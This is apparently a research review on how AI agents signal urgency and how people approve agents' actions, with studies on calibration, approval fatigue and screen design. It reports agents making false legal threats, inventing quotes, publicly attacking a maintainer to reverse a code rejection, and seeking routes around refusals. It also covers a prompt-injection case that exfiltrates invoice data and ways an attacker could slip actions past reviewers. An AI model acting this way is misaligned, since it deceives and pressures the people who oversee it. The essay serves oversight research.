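Scoring is difficult partly because a high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low score requires ruling out any worse route, which a report rarely does. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and also mentioned what the attacker could do next. Every model that gave a usable rating scored the loss of confidential data as high, although the flaw itself exposed none. Models also tended to assume the worst when a report left out details.

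Most of the models were old, but a newer one made a similar error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored a flaw that let someone change an account's email address without a password at 6.1, after inferring an account takeover that was not claimed in the report. When the researchers separated the observed effects from the claimed consequences, the score fell to 4.2. The human reference scores were also inconsistent, with two published scores for this flaw at 3.5 and 8.1.

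Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that rating for 62.4%, found another 28.2% to be real but less severe, and judged 9.4% not valid. Agreement was higher in an earlier sample of 198 reports, where reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in about 90% of cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch*.

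By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of 6,376 findings as real, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard. That figure measures only whether the flaws exist, so it cannot show whether the severity ratings had improved. The May figures cover only flaws the model had rated as high in severity, so they cannot show how many serious flaws it rated too low.

### What a calibrated "Critical" would mean

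An urgency label on an approval request is calibrated if delay would cause harm as often as the label implies. Suppose a company's policy says that "Critical" means waiting an hour for a decision would more likely than not cause harm, and a review of 1,000 requests finds the following.

| Label | Requests | Harm if the decision waits an hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 50 | 10 | 20% |
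| High | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Normal | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

The label is badly calibrated, because 40 of the 50 requests marked critical could have waited. It still ranks requests well, since a request marked critical is 40 times as likely to be time-sensitive as one marked normal. The company could keep the label from misleading reviewers, without changing the model, by telling them that about one in five requests marked critical can't wait an hour.

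If the system instead marked every "High" request as "Critical", the "Critical" label would cover 16 of the 20 time-sensitive requests rather than 10. But only 8% of "Critical" requests would be time-sensitive, and reviewers could no longer tell which 50 to open first.

The tests above don't measure calibration in this sense, because they mostly compare labels with expert opinion rather than with what happened to cases that waited. The reference scales also measure things other than urgency. The Emergency Severity Index includes the resources a patient will need, and CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, not how soon someone will exploit it. Anthropic reports that a high-severity or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a "critical" label there is little evidence that someone must act within the hour.

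In one study in the primary-care review, 53% of the patients whom the tool marked as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some of them may have needed one, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate.

The urgency of approval requests is also hard to verify, because if a reviewer answers in two minutes, nobody learns what an hour's delay would have done. A company could study requests that waited for reasons unrelated to their urgency, such as arriving overnight, though these may differ from daytime requests.

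### Agents that escalate without cause

An agent can also convey urgency through its wording, which can be very inaccurate. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock by email and paying a fee of $2 a day.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. The supplier had sent the goods. The model emailed the supplier every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second. It demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50 and threatened "total nuclear legal intervention". Simulated suppliers replied only when a new day began, so the supplier could not have met the one-second deadline.

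Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misjudged when a delivery would arrive. It sent emails marked "URGENT" about the collapse of the business, declared the business closed, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These runs show that an agent's language can grow more urgent while its evidence stays the same, but they were among the worst of five per model, so they don't show how common this is. In the Haiku run, checking the inventory again would have corrected the mistake, but a person reading only the emails could not have known that.

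Results for later models are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from the company behind the simulation, found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in other recent Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model as a step back. Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the model also put threats in business emails. Opus 5 applied this pressure to make money, whereas the 2025 threats came from a misunderstanding, so its behaviour doesn't show whether newer models still raise false alarms by mistake.

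Anthropic's Alignment Science blog (2026) describes an incident outside the simulations that relates more closely to human approval. A volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### Why urgency might become inflated

Unequal penalties in training are one possible cause of false alarms. If training penalises a missed emergency 19 times as heavily as a false one, the model minimises its expected penalty by marking every case that has more than a 5% chance of being an emergency. About 19 in 20 of the cases just above that threshold are false alarms. A reviewer who reads the label as "probably an emergency" will overestimate how likely those cases are to be real emergencies.

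The psychiatric results partly fit this explanation. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-rate other cases more. The chatbots ranked cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. But when Weilnhammer and colleagues redrew those lines for each chatbot, accuracy improved on newly written messages about the same cases without increasing the number of missed emergencies, so some of the over-rating had given patients no extra protection.

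It is less clear why the lines were in the wrong place. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the models' training text contains many stories of people getting worse, or that later training rewarded caution. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the ChatGPT Health study, a reviewer suggests that training data might also pull ratings towards the middle. These studies provide no direct experimental support for any of these explanations.

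Exaggeration in the text a model is given may also inflate its ratings. Outside researchers usually earn more for reporting severe flaws, which gives them a reason to describe the worst that could happen. Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely and linked over-rating to such wording. Their evidence is suggestive, but four reports are too few to show how often the wording is the cause.

The earlier alarm experiments suggested that more urgent alarms can get people to respond more often. Urgent wording could therefore spread without anyone intending it if developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, or if a product team judges a design by how quickly users answer. Andon Labs argues more generally that models adopt bad behaviour that their training rewards and find ways to rationalise it. But none of the studies above tested whether rewarding quick approvals makes an agent's requests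 sound more urgent. An agent might also overstate urgency deliberately to mislead a reviewer, so any urgency label it gives its own request needs an independent check.

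## How people approve the actions of AI agents

An agent's claim that its request is urgent needs an independent check, and with coding agents the user is often the one who checks. Several studies from 2026 measure how well users review agents' requests. Almost all of them used ordinary requests without an urgency signal, such as a label or a countdown, so their results provide a baseline for how carefully users review requests.

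### A permission prompt, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes what happens in Manual mode when the agent wants to run a project's tests.

1. The model proposes the command npm test. Claude Code compares it with rules that the user has saved, which can forbid a command, require a prompt or allow it. Certain commands that only read information, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt.
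2. If no rule settles the matter, the agent pauses and a prompt appears. It shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?"
3. The user can choose "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that start with npm test, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead, or "No".
4. After a yes, the command runs. After a plain no, the agent stops. If the user adds a comment to the refusal, the agent receives it as the reason and carries on.

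Three of the four answers to the prompt let the command run, and two of those also lead to fewer prompts later. "Don't ask again" saves a rule for future sessions in the same project, so one click can approve commands the user has not seen yet.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. It notes that the model writes the description in the approval prompt, so a calm explanation can accompany a dangerous command. Four of the five harnesses it tested wait for an answer without a time limit, so any hurry their users feel comes from elsewhere, such as a deadline or the wish to see the task finished.

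### Approval rates in everyday use

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code in August 2026 is similar to other reported rates. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report 97.1% for one week's use of Kiro, another coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, so users refused about one in 220 of all its actions.

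Claude Code users reject plans much more often than commands, turning down 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user may dislike a safe approach to a problem but is unlikely to object to a command that runs the tests. The 39% rejection rate does at least show that users are willing to refuse the agent's proposals.

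Approval fatigue can make people click without reading or turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31. Approval rates miss some of the most fatigued users, because people who have turned off the prompts no longer approve or refuse anything.

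### One dangerous command among many

In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused the dangerous command planted in their session. The command never ran, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually detectable.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people who use agents. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click without reading may get through 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

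The artificial environment gave the testers less reason to refuse, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Users also let harmful actions through in real sessions. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This figure covers only flagged sessions and leaves out harmful actions that users stopped, so it is not an error rate for approvals in general.

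Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they stopped reading or became readier to approve. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on, the same share of prompts that Claude Code users refuse. With a catch rate of 17%, their d′ (how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones) would be about 0.9. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands late in the session, a catch rate of 5% would mean that d′ had fallen to about 0.2. If they refused only 0.5% of them by then, d′ would still be about 0.9, and only their threshold for refusing would have risen.

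People catch far more threats when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed over 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, although 7% of players approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

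About 34% of the commands in the game were threats. According to the formula for the best decision threshold, a person who expects 2% of requests to be harmful should demand about 25 times as much evidence before refusing as one who expects 34%, if the costs of each error stay the same. Part of the gap between players and testers could therefore come from reasonable expectations about how common threats are. The game had no untimed version, so the effect of its time pressure is unknown.

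### Rules that users write in advance

If people approve too much when a prompt interrupts them, having them decide beforehand might help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

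One group approved or refused each action. The second answered prompts only for the ten actions that a model had not cleared, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model cleared routine actions | Wrote rules in advance |
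|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions that took place | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

After statistical adjustment, the written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group with rules, but the result was similar without them.

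The rules protected people poorly because most of them only required the agent to ask for approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that took place in this group ran automatically. Before the simulation, participants had also said that the agent should never take certain actions. They later received prompts about such actions in 56 cases and approved 24 of them.

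The 66.8% figure exaggerates how permissive the group with rules was, because people who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it. But of all overreaching actions, including those the rules blocked, 60.4% still took place. Yan's experiment cannot show why. People who write rules may feel already protected, but participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Both groups with fewer prompts approved a larger share of the overreaching actions, which does not fit the simple idea that every extra prompt makes people less careful. The test is weak, though, because the study took only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to develop.

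Some of the approvals may also have been deliberate. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as overreach because the assigned task required neither, but many people would welcome the phone call. Excluding the call lowers the group's approval rate for overreaching actions from 40% to 32%.

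The share of bad requests that people refuse varies widely between these studies and the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

| People deciding | What made a request bad | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Clearly dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Game players | Threat from a compromised agent | About 34% | About 66% |
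| People without software backgrounds | Action beyond the assigned task | 39% | 60% |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | Violation of the user's instructions | 50% | 45% |

Only the testers approved requests under everyday conditions, where bad requests are rare and approving is a side task. The volunteers' prompt often left out the earlier steps that made a request unsafe. Some dangerous requests get through because nobody reads them, and others because the prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

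### Reviewers who approve more with experience

Sessions in these experiments lasted minutes or hours, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for up to six months as they reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, and together they did 11,429 reviews in 2025. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten equal groups (deciles) by how many the reviewer had already done.

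| | Least experienced decile | Most experienced decile |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments, so not every review without an approval was a refusal. The deciles may also contain different mixes of people, since only frequent reviewers reach high review counts. A safer comparison, between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, shows a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, while 28% approved less often.

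Reviewers might have approved more because they became habituated and checked less. The 22% fall in comments fits this explanation, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

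Reviewers might also have had good reason to trust the agents more. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure code quality. But approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which suggests that steady improvement in the agents was not the whole explanation. The typical size of the changes also stayed the same, so reviewers were not receiving smaller ones. However, experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the code they received even without updates to the agents.

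Reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general. In January, reviewers in the same projects approved 37.8% of pull requests from people and 30.7% of those from agents. By June, the approval rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even though reviewers seemed to check less. A backlog might explain both changes. The recorded time includes waiting, so reviewers may have been under time pressure, with longer queues and less time spent on each item. But pull requests that had waited longer were not significantly more likely to be approved, which gives little support to the idea that the backlog itself caused the approvals.

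The data fit a mix of all three explanations. A change in how people respond does not show whether their judgement got worse, as was also true of the nurses who had heard many alarms. To find out whether experienced reviewers approve more faulty pull requests, researchers would need to test them on pull requests with known faults.

### What developers approve without a close look

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. The type that developers check least can still cause harm, because an internet connection can be used to send out stolen data.

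Developers who reviewed code carefully did not reliably take the same care when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. A later code review might not reveal a dangerous command, because the command may leave no trace in the finished code.

Developers who knew of problems with agents were less cautious about approving their actions. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show which came first, and people may hear about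 more problems because they give their agents more freedom.

Some developers may watch the agent work instead of checking each request. In the same survey, 57% said they monitored the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. Wu and colleagues cite the same usage research as showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This resembles a move from approving actions in advance to stopping harmful ones, which works only if the user notices them in time.

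In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 about permission requests. Survey respondents could select several answers.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
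| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

People may overestimate how careful they are. The testers in Anthropic's study refused far fewer dangerous commands than these answers would suggest, although they were different people in an artificial setting. The answers are more useful for learning what attracts attention. An attacker could try to avoid the features that make developers look closely, for example by hiding a deletion inside a script whose name matches the task.

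### How urgency might change approvals

None of these studies varied an urgency signal, so they show how little people check without one, but not whether a signal would increase or reduce checking. The closest evidence comes from the interviews by Salerno and colleagues. One practitioner with three hours left to deliver said "I'm not going to read anything", and another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. These accounts suggest that the time pressure of a real deadline reduces checking, but a red label on a prompt may not have the same effect.

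A distracting signal can do only limited extra damage when reviewers already catch few harmful requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and an urgency signal halves the catch rate. Reviewers who normally catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would miss one or two more harmful requests, while reviewers who normally catch 75% would miss seven or eight more. A test on people who approve almost everything could therefore find little harm from a signal that would seriously impair careful reviewers.

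An urgency signal could also improve approvals by interrupting the habit of approving commands unread. Developers say they look more closely at unexpected requests, so a rare warning might persuade them to read the command. If the warning appeared on every tenth prompt, it would soon stop being unexpected. A user who has stopped reading commands may also rely on the signal alone, and the quality of the approval would then depend on whether the signal is right.

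## How to present urgency on an approval screen

An urgency signal helps an approver only if it is accurate and the approver still examines the request. Researchers have tested few ways to achieve this on approval screens, so some of the choices below rest on experience with alarms and cockpits, or on reasoning alone.

### Give four quantities instead of one label

An approval screen can avoid the ambiguity of a "Critical" label by showing on separate lines how likely harm is, how bad it would be, when it would occur and how much waiting would cost. In the payment-page example, the reviewer could then compare the $1,000 cost of reading the script with the $5,760 expected loss from running it unread.

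Colour is a poor substitute for these lines because its meaning varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends red for actions that cannot be undone and green for those that users can easily reverse. In an aircraft cockpit, red means the crew must respond immediately. A reviewer who interpreted red that way on an agent's screen would hurry through the requests that most need a slow reading, a mistake that the words "Cannot be undone" avoid.

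The evidence for using four separate lines instead of a single label is indirect, because no study has compared the two on approval requests. Likelihood displays helped people decide which alarms to act on, and drone operators caught more problems when alerts contained information they did not already expect.

Separate lines for lost sales and the chance of harm take longer to read, and someone has to supply the estimates. The estimate of lost sales can come from the shop's records, but the chance of harm should come from a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. If nobody has a sound estimate, "Unknown" is better than an invented 2%, which would look like a measurement.

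### Show a countdown only for a real deadline

On-screen timers made people work faster in the puzzle experiment, and those without advice made worse decisions. If nothing happens when a timer reaches zero, the reviewer has hurried for no reason. A real deadline is worth showing because the reviewer can plan around it. For example, "The bank stops same-day transfers at 17:00; after that, the payment goes out tomorrow" gives the time, the source and the consequence.

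Showing the source of a deadline matters most when the agent copied it from somewhere else. If a shop's website shows a fake "offer ends in 10 minutes", the agent may repeat it on the approval screen, where the reviewer is more likely to believe it. The screen should attribute the claim to the shop and mark it as unverified.

Some deadlines leave a person too little time to review a request. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends setting alarms early enough for operators to complete a defined response before conditions get worse. By the same principle, a script that takes five minutes to read should not reach the reviewer one minute before a deadline. The agent should request approval earlier, or the organisation should decide in advance what happens when there is no time for review.

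Even an accurate countdown can rush people, as the pedestrian-crossing timers did with some drivers. When the deadline is hours away, showing it as a time of day probably creates less pressure than counting down the seconds, but this is a judgment rather than a research finding.

### Decide what happens without a reply

When an approval request expires, the system can refuse the action, approve it or take a safe holding action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, lets each organisation choose whether a timeout ends the operation or puts it on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling users what will happen if they don't respond, and having the agent pause rather than proceed.

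The best choice depends on how long the reviewer may be away. Suppose running setup.py without reading it would repair the payment page but has an expected loss of $5,760. The shop could also switch customers to a backup payment provider, which would save three-quarters of the sales that would otherwise be lost. The table shows the expected loss if the reviewer decides after returning.

| Reviewer away for | Refuse (page stays broken) | Approve (script runs unread) | Hold (backup provider) |
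|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $2,000 | $5,760 | $500 |
| 1 hour | $12,000 | $5,760 | $3,000 |
| 3 hours | $36,000 | $5,760 | $9,000 |

Refusal is cheaper than approval for absences of up to 29 minutes, and holding is cheaper for almost two hours.

Treating an expired request as refused suits an agent's proposal to delete last year's backups, because waiting does almost no harm and the deletion is permanent. But Salerno and colleagues point out that agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, so the system has to tell the agent that an expired request does not permit it to try something similar.

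Approving a request automatically when its time limit expires works well for a temporary freeze on an account that is leaking data, because the delay does more damage than the freeze. For more harmful actions, this default is dangerous because an attacker only has to trigger the request while the reviewer is asleep.

A holding action suits the payment page, where running the script and delaying it could both do harm. It requires a safe intermediate state, which someone has to build and test beforehand. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the exact request and resumes from the same point after approval, so the details of the action cannot change. But the situation may change overnight and make the repair wrong, so the system should check the circumstances again before it runs an old request. In the same design, the agent can do other work while it waits, so a slow answer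 delays less work.

### Ration the top level

Engineers who design alarms have long tried to keep the highest priority rare. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, bases priority on how severe the harm would be and how soon it would come. Guidance reproduced in Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2* calls a problem "immediate" if it can injure or kill within seconds to several minutes, "prompt" if that would take several to many minutes, and "delayed" if it would take many minutes to hours. For example, a stopped heart is immediate and a failed feeding pump is delayed. The guidance recommends the lowest priority that fits the risk and notes that many kinds of equipment need no high-priority alarms.

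*When Is an Alarm Not an Alarm?* (O'Brien, 2018) describes a draft amendment that relates each alarm priority to the carer's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule for cockpit alerts, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), ranks them by how soon the crew must notice and respond. According to exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 recommend how often operators of process plants, such as refineries, should see alarms of each priority.

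| Setting | Top level | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment (draft amendment) | Interrupt current work | Replan current work | Plan future work |
| Cockpit | Notice and respond immediately (red) | Notice immediately, respond afterwards (amber or yellow) | Notice, and perhaps respond later (any colour except red or green) |
| Process plant | About 5% of alarms | About 15% | About 80% |

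The medical and cockpit schemes give the top level a meaning that reviewers could learn, such as "stop what you are doing". A request to delete last year's backups would not meet that definition. The cockpit rule also limits the use of red and amber for anything other than alerts. An approval screen that used red for its logo, its Deny button and its critical requests would make red a weaker signal of urgency.

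Real plants often miss the targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports that 35% of alarms across several industries were high priority, against a recommended 5%. Average alarm counts ranged from 900 to 2,000 a day, against a recommended 144. In an engineering dissertation, Hills found that one company gave its alarms high priority five to six times as often as the standard allows.

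The share of high-priority alarms operators see can differ greatly from the share designers configure. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity and one went off 921 times in a week. If that alarm had been high priority, operators would have seen a stream of high-priority alarms even if only 5% of alarm types were configured that way. A company should therefore count the urgency labels reviewers receive on approval requests rather than the rules that assign them.

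These schemes draw on engineering experience and accident investigations. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. Such cases show that too many alarms are dangerous, but they don't establish that 5% is the right share for the top level.

Labels can meet the target and still be inaccurate. The company in the earlier calibration example had exactly 5% critical, 15% high and 80% normal requests, yet 40 of its 50 critical requests could have waited. A strict quota could also push a real emergency down a level on a day with many emergencies. The target works better as a prompt to investigate than as a limit that software enforces.

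### Show what the action would do

The best direct evidence on approval screens comes from the November 2026 experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four screens. The simplest was a conventional prompt.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for approval to send. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are permitted.

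The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In this case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to judge whether this broke the instructions.

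| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Wrongful approvals fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, while wrongful rejections rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Calculated from these rates, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, which means reviewers got better at distinguishing requests they should approve from those they should reject. β fell from about 2.6 to 1.4, which means they also became more willing to reject requests.

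Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Comparing the third and fourth screens isolates the effect of organising those facts. The further drop was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so it may be due to chance. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these screens.

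The fourth screen's drawbacks would be larger in a real queue. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests of which 20 were harmful, reviewers using the fourth screen would stop about six more harmful requests than those using the first. They would also wrongly reject about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours reading. The fourth screen is the better choice if a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, but not if it is only five times as bad. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests where such requests are rare.

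The statement of consequences also has to be accurate, which the experiment assumed. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusts a clear statement may overlook what it leaves out, so the screen should link each claim to the recorded events and show where records are missing. The statement should also come from those records rather than from the agent.

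### Make people think before they answer

A screen can add friction, meaning a deliberate obstacle that slows the reviewer down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds on 199 participants, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and then choose a healthier replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

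Some participants saw the system's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to request it or wait 30 seconds for it. When the advice about which ingredient to remove was wrong, people who faced one of these obstacles followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the immediate group. People who got no advice were right on 49% of the same questions, so the obstacles restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

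Across all questions, with good and bad advice combined, the obstacles made no significant difference. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy on questions with good advice from about 72% to 67%. A similar pattern on an approval screen would mean that people approve fewer bad requests but reject more good ones.

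People also found the designs with obstacles more complex, and they handled wrong advice best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. So a company that chooses an approval screen by staff preference could pick the one that protects least against wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three obstacles, so their experiment cannot show whether waiting works as well as thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested waiting and thinking separately in a writing task with 398 people. One group could have an AI system write text only after stating a position and an argument for it. Another group got access after the same delays, whatever they had written. All participants then looked, without help, for errors in AI-written passages.

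The group that had to think first finished this check faster than the matched-delay group, identified errors about as accurately and classified them better. This favours asking approvers for a contribution over making them wait. The evidence is limited because Su and colleagues recruited the matched-delay group later rather than assigning people to it randomly, and because writing an essay differs from vetting a command.

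Requiring a response can also fail to help. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by praising a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate program monitored the conversation and showed some participants a barking cartoon dog with a question about the suspect message.

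| Protection | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Timely warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Timely warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced the share of people who chose the worse hotel, from 50% with no protection to 13%. The warning that required a reply was not significantly better than either the dismissible warning or no protection. With 30 people in each group, the experiment is too small to establish that requiring a reply made the warning less effective.

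Buçinca and colleagues made people think before they saw the advice, whereas people typed the written reply after a message had already influenced them. People in the two warning groups also each received about 13 warnings in roughly half an hour, nearly a third of them at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Typing a reply that often may have become a chore. The study did not measure how often people rejected good recommendations, so part of the drop in compliance could reflect general suspicion.

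These results support showing a timely, specific warning on most risky approval requests. Only the few requests that nobody can undo should require an action before approval, and that action should involve the request itself, such as opening the lines that touch customer orders. In the shop, a 30-second delay costs $100 in lost sales, much less than the expected loss from running the script unread. Requiring the same 30-second step for every routine command would take hours of the team's time, and people would learn to click past it.

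### Ask less often

People can spend more time on each approval request when they receive fewer of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to reduce the number of requests, in which software blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

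| | Little damage | Serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Allow and record (edit a draft) | Ask, with a way to undo it ready (change live payment settings) |
| **Irreversible** | Group requests for one review (delete temporary files) | Ask every time, with friction (wipe a database) |

The examples in the table are judgment calls. People have to approve harmless work if the categories are too coarse, and someone has to maintain a complicated classifier if they are too fine. An action can be reversible in principle but not in practice, as when an email has a "recall" button but the recipient has already read it.

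For longer tasks, the agent can ask for approval at selected points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled the choice of points as a balance between time spent checking and time spent redoing work after an error. In their experiment, 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. Checks at points chosen by their model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred these checks.

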